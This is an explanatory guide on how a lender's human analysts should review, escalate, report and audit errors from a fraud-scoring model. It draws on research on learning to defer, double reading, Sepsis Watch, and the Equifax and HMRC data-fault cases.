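Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining, whoever takes the case next. David Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores how good the person is, and proposed a method called learning to defer. Developers train it on past cases that include both the true outcome and a person's decision, so that it learns where the person tends to be right. In its simplest form, the system passes on a case when:

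probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the model is right

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to its answer on each of two applications. It would pass an investigator the one she has a 75% chance of getting right, and keep the one where her chance is 60%. Chow's rule would treat both the same way.

The closest work to the lender's problem comes from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for assigning cases to fraud analysts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a case. A program then assigns the cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. The system reduced that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. But the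 nine analysts were simulated, so the result shows that the method can work if real analysts behave like the simulated ones.

Alves and colleagues point out that earlier methods for teams usually needed every reviewer's decision on every training case, whereas a real fraud team normally has one decision per case. Most methods also ignored how much work people could take on. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) adds that these methods need the true outcome, which a company never learns for many of the purchases it declines. The lender also lacks outcomes for the applicants it refuses.

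Most methods also assume that a reviewer is equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right and sends that reviewer fewer cases when performance drops. It did better than a standard method in tests with simulated reviewers. The lender may not learn for months whether this morning's decisions were right, so it would struggle to use this system. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models how accuracy changes as work builds up, but the fatigue in its tests was also simulated.

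People may also behave differently once they know that a machine has passed them a case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers varied what they told people about each one. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred, perhaps because they looked harder. Seeing the model's answer made them less accurate on average.

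People also tended to misclassify the same photographs as the model. When shown no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of the others, no better than guessing. Assuming that reviewers are as accurate on deferred cases as on ordinary ones will therefore overstate the benefit of deferring. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other tasks, but the lender can easily measure its own reviewers' error rate on old hard cases with known outcomes, and should do so before paying for a learned system.

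### When senior staff run out of time

Suppose analysts escalate 10% of the 2,780 monthly alerts, or 278. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take 139 hours. If senior staff have 120 hours a month, they can review 240 alerts, about 8.6% of the total.

The other 38 cases each month join a queue. After six months it contains 228 cases, nearly a month's work, so a new case waits almost a month for an answer due within a day. Some cases then go without a review because their deadlines pass, regardless of how much they needed one. Senior staff will probably review fewer than 240 cases a month, because cases don't arrive evenly and a busy week can leave a backlog that they have no spare hours to clear.

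The lender should choose what to drop by how much a review would save. With the earlier costs and a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, the savings are:

| Chance of fraud | Cheaper choice without a review | Cost | Cost with a review | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Release | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 9% | Release | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| 14% | Refuse | 86 | 63 | 23 |
| 20% | Refuse | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| 24% | Refuse | 76 | 72 | 4 |

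Reviews save the most at around 9%, where releasing and refusing cost about the same. Dropping 38 cases at 6% would cost the lender about 190 a month, while dropping 38 at 9% would cost about 1,200. Large loans need their own calculation because a fraud costs more. If some reviews take much longer than others, the lender should compare the saving per minute. Cases that analysts have no authority to decide must stay in the queue, however little reviewing them saves.

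The fraud manager could tell analysts each Monday which rule to tighten, for instance by raising the loan limit from 20,000 to 25,000. Cutting every review to 26 minutes would also fit all 278 cases into 120 hours, but if that raised the error rate from 10% to 20%, many of the reviews would no longer be worth doing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* suggests that an investigator who is better than everyone else should take only the cases the others are most likely to get wrong.

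### Keeping the second opinion independent

A second reviewer adds little if she simply agrees with the first. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden.

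When the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, a slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%), and the number of cancers found did not clearly differ. Some of this probably reflects differences between centres, since first readers also recalled fewer women in this group, and hiding their decisions from the second reader could not have affected them.

Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader who could not see the first one's decision found 82 more cancers in 99,013 screenings, but also caused 530 more false positives. The lender would also get more false alarms if it refused every applicant whom either reviewer suspected. It should ask a third person to settle disagreements. The English centres settle theirs with either a third reader or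 a group decision.

Telling people to work independently isn't enough. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review, describes an Australian children's hospital whose policy required an independent second check for most medicines. Observers found that only 1.0% of the mandatory checks were independent. In 92.5%, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second nurse. The lender's software should therefore hide the score and the analyst's opinion until the reviewer has recorded a view. The analyst can still send facts and a question, such as "This phone number is also on a fraudulent application from last spring. Are the two applicants connected?"

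Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's advice. They asked 150 members of the public to judge whether defendants were guilty. In one case, the AI's advice contradicted the evidence. Among people who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. But after the first group saw the advice and could revise their answers, only 43.2% were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. When the advice was correct, people who saw it first did better.

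Professionals may hold to their first view more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's flags agreed with 65% of the problems it flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. They took no longer on average, and later changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional findings. Overall accuracy was about the same, because seeing the flags first helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Time pressure could weaken this independence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts' final estimates moved towards an AI's suggestion whether it was better or worse than their own, and that the effect seemed stronger when they were short of time.

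The lender should save the reviewer's first opinion and then show her the score, which may reflect something she missed. If she changes her mind, she should note which fact persuaded her. If she can't name one, the case should go to the third person.

The same precaution applies if the second opinion comes from a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers instructed an AI to analyse a patient's case before considering the doctor's view, but that view still appeared to influence its answers. Leaving the first opinion out of the model's input is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

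### How Duke staffed Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis in emergency patients, in November 2018. An earlier warning system had tired staff with alerts without improving patients' outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explain that the hospital therefore sent the new alerts to its rapid response nurses, who are experienced in critical care.

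One nurse per 12-hour shift watched the alerts on a tablet, alongside other duties. She read the record of each patient who had sepsis or was at high risk, then phoned the emergency physician in charge. Treatment for sepsis began only if the physician agreed. Before the launch, the team ran the model silently for three months and set the threshold partly by workload, with a limit of four high-risk alerts per nurse per hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk.

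Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians. Physicians found a nurse's call harder to ignore than an on-screen alert, but the calls interrupted them and often gave them no new information. Nurses learned to group several patients into one call and to avoid calling during shift changes. If a physician was resuscitating someone, a nurse might wait an hour or two for an answer. The hospital later dropped the calls about patients whose physicians had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

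The nurses also found it hard to press a disagreement. They worked elsewhere in the hospital, had not examined the patient and often didn't know the physician. One said that if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, she didn't argue. The lender's analysts could be just as reluctant to challenge a senior investigator, so they need a named person they can take a disagreement to.

Neither study shows that the arrangement helped patients. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the figures it quotes come from before the launch. No lender seems to have published an equally detailed account of how it escalates fraud cases.

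### Who may switch the model off

A senior investigator sees hard cases from all ten analysts, so she may be the first to notice that several have something in common. If five in a week involve the same odd input, she should report a suspected error, and the model owner should look at it that day. Someone then has to decide whether the lender can keep using the model.

The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends clear responsibilities and says a monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems. It also says people who challenge a model need enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. It doesn't say who may suspend a model, so the lender has to write that down itself.

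The model owner and the head of fraud should each be able to suspend the model without the other's consent, because an owner may be slow to accept that the model has failed. If a validator wants it suspended, senior management should decide the same day. Nobody should switch it back on until a validator has confirmed the repair.

Suspending the model can do more damage than the fault. The broken account link caused 60 extra false alarms a month. Even if analysts refused all 60 customers, the lender would lose 6,000 a month by the earlier figures. Without the model, the lender could miss the 800 frauds a month that the model now flags, at a cost of up to 800,000, or about 27,000 a day. Warning analysts to ignore account age is clearly better. The lender could also suspend the score for one affected group, or return to an earlier version of the model that doesn't use the faulty input. Full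 suspension makes sense when the scores have become meaningless, or when they may be unlawfully harming a group of customers and the lender can't isolate the problem.

If the model is turned off, the software should remove the scores from the screen so that nobody relies on old ones. Analysts can't read all 100,000 applications, and if they picked 2,780 at random, they would find only about 28 frauds, so the lender needs to prepare simple substitute rules in advance. It could send analysts the largest loans and any application that shares a phone number with a known fraud, and delay payment on other loans until staff have checked the applicant's identity. Senior staff should expect more escalations, because analysts will have less information. The lender should rehearse the switch to these rules once a year, since untested rules may flag 10,000 applications on the first day.

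## Investigating reports and finding what nobody reported

When the analyst reports the nine-year customer's false zero, the model owner receives one case number, one score and two short sentences. The owner has to work out what went wrong, whether it is still happening and who else it affected. Analysts won't notice or report every fault, so the owner also needs a way to estimate how many go unreported.

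### Reproducing the score

The analyst chose "It may be affecting other cases now", so someone from the owner's team rings her within the hour. The owner then runs version 4 of the model on the inputs that the software saved at 10:42 on 13 October. The result is 64, the same as on her screen, so the model calculated correctly from what it received. When the owner replaces the zero with the true account age, about 3,500 days, the score falls to 3, well below the threshold, so there should have been no alert about the man.

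If the rerun had given 40 instead of 64, it would have meant that the live software was not running the model the validators approved. If the score had still been 64 and every input had been right, the owner would have had to compare the application with similar past ones.

Reproducing a fault can be hard even for the company that wrote the software. In spring 2026, the AI company Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause of one fault in Claude Code, its programming tool. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the fault from its engineers, and the faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

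### What the software has to log

| What to log | Why the owner needs it |
|---|---|
| Every input as the model received it, with its source and the time | To see whether the data were wrong at that moment |
| Versions of the model and the surrounding software, and the threshold | To repeat the same calculation |
| The score, and any reasons or warnings on the screen | To know what the analyst saw |
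| The decision, who made it and when, and any override reason | To find people whom the fault may have harmed |
| The outcome, once known | To compare scores with what happened |

The software should log this for all 100,000 applications, because a fault can also push a fraudulent application's score below the threshold. The log should include a copy of the original inputs, not just the customer's number, because investigators who look up the data later can't otherwise tell a fault from an ordinary update. When Fogliato and colleagues recalculated Allegheny's scores, some inputs differed from the originals because of the false zeros, and others because the facts had changed since the call, such as which adult the county identified as the perpetrator.

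For a language model, the log must also include the full instructions, the document and the reply. A single rerun proves little because the score may vary even when the input is the same, so the owner should run the same case perhaps 20 times and check whether the original score falls within the usual spread.

Staff must also be able to search the records. The UK National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines a scheme in which the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used airline data to find parents who had moved abroad but still claimed Child Benefit. From August to October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. Some received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many, because it could not easily extract the data. The scheme matched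 records rather than using a statistical model, but its staff also had to act on flags that were often wrong.

### Classifying the cause

| Cause | Example at the lender | How the owner recognises it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Someone typed an income of 300,000 instead of 30,000 | The source record is wrong | Correct it and rescore |
| Software fault | A broken link turns account age into zero | The source record is right, but the model received something else | Repair the software |
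| Use outside the model's purpose | An underwriter sets a credit limit from the fraud score | The score is sound, but it doesn't answer the question | Stop the use |
| Systematic weakness | Car dealers' applications score too high | Inputs are right, but the group's scores don't match its outcomes | Retrain the model, or warn analysts |
| Threshold no longer fits | Each fraud now costs the lender twice as much | Scores match outcomes, but costs or staffing have changed | Choose a new threshold |
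| Chance | The man with the van | Inputs are right, and similar scores match outcomes | Explain this to the analyst |

A single file can reveal wrong data, a software fault or misuse. The owner needs outcomes from many similar cases to tell a systematic weakness from chance, and those outcomes may take months to arrive. Until then, the owner should record the cause as "not yet known" instead of closing each report as chance.

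The owner should also check the original record instead of asking the data's supplier whether the data is right. In an order against the credit bureau Equifax, the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2025) found that the company usually accepted the supplier's answer to a customer's dispute without any review, even when the customer's own documents contradicted it. Equifax's procedures also encouraged staff to describe disputes with a few generic codes, so the supplier might never learn exactly what the customer was disputing.

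### Judging severity and containing the harm

Severity depends on how many people the fault affects, how badly it could hurt them, whether the lender can undo the harm and whether the fault is still active. The owner seldom knows all this on the first day, so they should base the first rating on the worst plausible case.

| Severity | Typical case | First response |
|---|---|---|
| High | People may have lost loans, or the fault is active and nobody knows its extent | Contain it the same day and tell the validators and senior management |
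| Medium | The fault is active, but analysts can work around it | Warn analysts the same day and set a date for the repair |
| Low | One wrong record and no wrong decision | Correct it and answer the analyst |

The false zero in account age is initially rated high. The owner tells analysts to ignore account age and to hold any refusal where the age shows as zero. The owner can give both instructions without knowing why the link broke. Suspending the whole model would do more harm than the fault.

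HMRC took longer to contain its problem. It realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it opened 9,839 new enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, according to the National Audit Office. It stopped opening them at the end of the month. If HMRC had paused new cases while staff looked into the first complaints, many eligible families would not have had their payments suspended.

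### Looking back at past cases

The analyst noticed the false zero on 13 October, but the fault could have started much earlier. The owner searches the log for long-standing customers with an account age of zero and finds the first on 14 September, when a software update broke the link for one type of account. By the time developers repaired it on 15 October, the false zero had gone into 1,900 applications. The owner rescores them all with the correct account age:

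| Effect of the false zero | Analyst's decision | Applications | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the score stayed below the threshold | None | 1,815 | Corrects the record |
| Created an alert | Released | 52 | Corrects the record |
| Created an alert | Refused | 8 | Contacts the applicant and reopens the case |
| Raised the score of an application that was an alert anyway | Released | 15 | Corrects the record |
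| Raised the score of an application that was an alert anyway | Refused | 10 | Has a second person review the file |

Analysts had sent only two reports about this fault. Without the look-back, the lender would never have found most of the eight people who may have lost a loan because of it. The developers must also correct the 1,900 records before they use them to train another model. If the fault had made scores too low, the owner would instead need to check loans the lender had already paid out.

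Equifax's errors show how large a look-back can become. According to the CFPB, a code change on 17 March 2022 made some scoring inputs count from a fixed date instead of the current one, and the error lasted until 8 April. Equifax later concluded that it had scored more than 600,000 people at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 scores had fallen by 25 points or more.

In the same month, another coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. Equifax repaired the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found 10,000 more duplicates, some dating back to January 2020. Repairing software doesn't correct the records it has already damaged, and checking past records may uncover older faults.

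A quick look-back may have to accept some mistakes. In its pilot, HMRC checked tax records for signs of UK employment before contacting anyone, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. In late October it brought back a simplified version and applied it to all open enquiries. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments without waiting for those families to prove anything. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the simplified check was less robust than the original and tended to favour claimants. Using such a check seems reasonable when most of the people affected are eligible and have lost income they rely on.

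### Answering the person who reported the fault

The owner can now give the analyst a full answer:

> You were right about case 48213. A link failed on 14 September and gave 1,900 applications a false account age of zero. We repaired it on 15 October and are contacting eight people whose applications we refused. You can rely on account age again.

The owner removes the temporary warning on the same day and updates the limits notice if the fault has changed any of its advice or figures.

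Many organisations answer less clearly. The CFPB found that Equifax sent some letters saying both that it had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted it. In about 250,000 letters, Equifax said an investigation was still under way after it had ended.

Hospital staff who report an incident often hear nothing back. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, cites a survey of staff who had reported an incident. Of these, 28% had received feedback on the action taken, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. In *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, some clinicians were frustrated by generic replies such as "we are recruiting".

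Staff say that getting no feedback discourages them from reporting. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a nurse at a South African hospital saw no point in reporting without feedback. A risk manager in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* said staff report more when they see action. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 232 nurses who had left exposures unreported were asked what would help; 55% chose feedback on the outcome and 59% chose an explicit no-blame policy.

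These are opinions, and nobody has yet proven that feedback leads people to report more. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, found no study that measured actual reporting rates as a main outcome. Better evidence may come from a programme that Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues describe in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025). Nurses choose one safety problem to report on, then hear what caused it and what the hospital will do. Nurses liked the programme in small pilots, and the team has begun a randomised trial in 20 nursing units.

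An organisation can also lose people's trust by answering reports poorly, even after it has fixed the fault. When Anthropic explained the problems with Claude Code, some customers said they had felt "gaslit" by its earlier replies, according to Fortune (2026).

### When single reports form a pattern

Suppose that in a later month analysts report 90 alerts, each for a different application, and the owner confirms a fault in 60 of them. Twelve of the 60 involve applications from a price-comparison website, which reach the lender through their own data feed. That feed supplies 5% of alerts, so the owner would expect it to account for about 3 of the 60.

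If the feed were no worse than the rest, each confirmed report would have a 5% chance of involving it. The chance of 12 or more among 60 is then:

P(12 or more) = Σ C(60, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(60 − *k*), for *k* from 12 to 60

Here C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reports from 60. The probability is about 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000. The owner can calculate it in a spreadsheet with 1 − BINOM.DIST(11, 60, 0.05, TRUE).

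Duplicates can create a false pattern. If 5 of the 12 had been second reports about the same applications, 7 would remain among 55 separate cases, and chance alone would produce 7 or more about 2 times in 100. Several reports from one afternoon's outage are also closer to one event than to many. The owner should count each case once but keep the duplicates, because a repeat may mean that a repair has failed. Equifax's policy was to presume that a customer's third dispute about an item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information. The CFPB found that the company had no adequate way to tell whether its own earlier mistake had caused the repeat.

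Searching many groups also produces false patterns. If the owner checked 20 feeds of this size, at least one would have a result as unusual as 7 in 55 about a third of the time, even if all were equally sound. A simple correction is to multiply the probability by the number of groups checked. For the comparison website, 20 × 0.00004 is 0.0008, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. For the weaker result, 20 × 0.02 is 0.4, so it could easily be chance. The owner could still test a weak pattern by choosing that one feed in advance and checking whether the excess continues next month.

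Even a strong cluster of reports doesn't prove that the feed is broken. One analyst may handle most of the feed's alerts and report more readily than her colleagues, or everyone may be watching the feed because they read last month's newsletter. The feed supplies about 139 alerts a month, so the owner can check the inputs on all of them.

HMRC's enquiries contained a much larger cluster. In a letter to Parliament, its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible, compared with about 61% overall. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland crossed a land border, so the airline data never recorded their return.

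Raw counts can hide this kind of problem when volumes are growing. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, but National Audit Office figures show that weekly calls also rose relative to open enquiries, from 4 per 100 in the week of 15 September to 13 per 100 two weeks later. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not increase. The lender should therefore track calls as well as complaints, and divide reports by the number of alerts.

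Faults can also overlap. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how some users began reporting worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025. At first the company could not tell these reports from ordinary variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that it investigated and found three separate bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the 2026 problems with Claude Code also came from three unrelated changes. Each affected different users at different times, so people described very different symptoms. The owner should therefore group reports by logged details such as feed, software version and time, as well as by what analysts wrote.

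### Why reports are a biased sample

The 60 confirmed reports don't represent all the faulty scores that month. Analysts see only alerts, so they mostly see errors that make scores too high. They also notice a false zero more easily than an income that is 10% too low, and may stop reporting a problem if nobody acts on it.

Hospital reports have the same kind of bias. Seferian and colleagues write that many reports describe similar, lower-risk events, while staff underreport the more dangerous ones. In the Dutch study *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, reviewers found adverse events in the records of 441 patients, and 348 patients were involved in an incident report, complaint or claim, but only 16 patients were in both groups. The reports were still useful because they covered other matters that staff or patients thought important, but they couldn't show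 how many adverse events occurred.

If the owner repaired only the faults that analysts reported most often, the less visible faults would remain.

### Estimating the faults nobody reported

The owner draws 300 of the month's 2,780 alerts at random to find out how many faulty scores analysts miss. An auditor compares every input with its source record, without knowing which alerts analysts had reported, and finds 30 faulty scores. That is 10% of the sample, so about 278 of all the alerts probably had faulty scores.

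Analysts had reported 6 of those 30, or one in five. If they also reported one in five of all faulty scores, their 60 confirmed reports imply a total of 300:

estimated total = confirmed reports × faults in the audit ÷ faults in both = 60 × 30 ÷ 6 = 300

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used it to count infections, lists four assumptions. At the lender, they would mean the following:

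- Both lists cover the same fixed set of cases, here one month's alerts.
- The owner can match cases between the lists, using case numbers.
- Neither list influences the other, which is why the auditor must not see the reports.
- Every faulty score has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

Analysts' reports break the last assumption, because obvious faults are easier to spot. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* that a random audit solves this problem. It doesn't matter how unrepresentative the reports are if the owner draws the other list at random. Comparing analysts' reports with customers' complaints would not work, because both lists would probably contain the most obvious faults. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low.

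The overlap of 6 is a small number on which to rest an estimate. With 4 matches the total would have been 450, and with 9 it would have been 200. *Estimating the Undetected Burden of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Adults* recommends a version called Chapman's method for small numbers:

(60 + 1) × (30 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1 = 269

Doerfler and colleagues also give a more precise method that combines the two lists. Of the 300 audited alerts, 294 had no confirmed report, and 24 of these (8.2%) were faulty. Applying that rate to all 2,720 alerts without a confirmed report gives an estimated 222 hidden faults, and adding the 60 known ones brings the total to 282.

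| Method | Estimated faulty scores | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 278 | 190 to 370 |
| Overlap, by Chapman's method | 269 | 170 to 600 |
| Audit and reports combined | 282 | 200 to 360 |

The overlap adds little to the audit's total. It is mainly useful for estimating the share of faults that analysts report, which was 20% here, with a range of about 10% to 37%. Even at the high end, most faults went unreported. Estimates of unreported events are often this uncertain. *Trust but verify* estimated that a health programme in Zimbabwe had missed 3,431 adverse events in three years, with a range from 1,483 to 8,070.

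None of these ranges allows for an auditor's mistakes. If the source record is wrong, the auditor will accept a faulty score. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method for signals that are sometimes wrong. The lender could start by asking a second auditor to repeat 50 of the checks and counting how often the two disagree. At 10 minutes each, the original 300 checks take 50 hours, so a small lender might do the audit once a quarter.

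### Finding frauds below the threshold

The same kind of audit does not work for frauds that the model misses. Only 200 of the 97,220 applications below the threshold are fraudulent, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To find 30 missed frauds, the lender would have to examine about 14,600 applications. At 35 minutes each, that would take its ten analysts more than five months and leave them no time to review alerts.

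The lender can still look for wrong inputs among low-scoring applications, because software can compare all 97,220 applications with their source records overnight. The software could also warn the owner when an input is suddenly zero or missing more often, like the software that Allegheny County was building in 2019. But these checks won't find a fraud with convincingly forged details.

To find frauds that nobody reported, the lender has to work backwards from what happens later. People who use stolen identities often have no intention of repaying, so the model's owner should have someone examine loans on which the borrower never made a payment. Suppose one month's applications produced 400 such loans, of which 120 were fraudulent. Reading those 400 files would uncover all 120 missed frauds, compared with about one in a random sample of 500. The Federal Reserve uses the term "outcomes analysis"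 for comparing a model's output with what happened, and says persistent deviations may mean that a bank should adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

Customers are another source of error reports. Someone who receives a demand to repay a loan she never took out may be the first to reveal a stolen identity. Staff who answer such calls need the same Report button, so that the owner can see whether the model received a wrong input or no sign of fraud.

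Both methods are slow, and a careful fraudster may make several payments first. The lender could get some earlier warning by sampling applications just below the threshold. If the 5,000 nearest to it contained 100 of the missed frauds, a random sample of 500 from that group would contain about 10. The owner would learn nothing from this sample about frauds with very low scores, though, and those are the most likely to come from a serious fault.

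### Measures of the reporting route, and how they mislead

Managers will want figures that show whether the reporting route works. The number of reports is the easiest to collect, but it can rise because staff are pressed to report as well as because there are more faults. In *Improving Resident Physician Participation in Reporting Patient Safety and Quality Concerns*, reports from trainee doctors at one institution rose from 29 in a year to 136 two years later. Part of the rise came from a new rule that every first-year trainee had to file at least one report. More senior trainees, whom the rule didn't cover, also reported more, so the rule doesn't explain the whole increase.

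A high share of confirmed reports can be a good or a bad sign. In the example, 60 out of 90 reports were confirmed, or 67%. If that share rose to 95%, analysts might have become better at spotting faults, or they might have stopped reporting anything they couldn't prove.

The share can also be badly wrong while cases are still open. Marks gives the percentage of HMRC's closed cases in which the claimant was ineligible. It was 19% in October 2025, 8% in November and December, 27% in January and 41% in February, before settling at 39% by July. Eligible claimants' cases had closed sooner, so in December the scheme looked far less accurate than it was. At the lender, explaining a sound score will probably take less time than tracing a fault, so early figures would also be too low. The owner should wait until nearly all of a month's reports have an answer before publishing that month's share.

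Average time to answer has a similar flaw, because it leaves out reports that are still open. If the owner answered 60 reports within a day and left 30 difficult ones open for three weeks, the average would still be a day or less. Managers should also see the number of open reports and the age of the oldest. A strict target might encourage the owner to reply "the score is sound" without checking, so the validators should re-examine a few closed reports each month.

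A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating. The rate could drop because developers repaired a fault or because analysts stopped checking, and the rate alone can't show whether analysts override the right scores.

The lender can test analysts directly by planting cases with known faults in the queue. Suppose the owner plants 20 in a month and analysts report 14, or 70%. The 95% range is 48% to 85%, so a few more or fewer reports next month would not be good evidence that analysts had improved or got worse. The test may also overstate the share of real faults that analysts report, because people who invent faults tend to choose clear ones and analysts may recognise a made-up customer. In the random audit, analysts had reported only 20% of real faults.

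Planted cases are most useful for comparing kinds of fault. If analysts report nearly every false zero but no wrong incomes, the owner knows that the screen should display income more clearly. The lender should tell analysts that it plants cases, use the results to improve the screen and the analysts' training instead of ranking them, and keep the invented files out of its statistics and training data. It also has to make sure that no planted case leads to a real payment or a mark on a real person's credit file.

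The share of audited faults that analysts had reported is probably the best single measure, despite its wide range, because it counts faults that nobody noticed. The owner can also track the time from the first faulty score to the repair, which is how long customers were exposed. For the broken account link, this was 31 days, 29 of them before anyone pressed Report.
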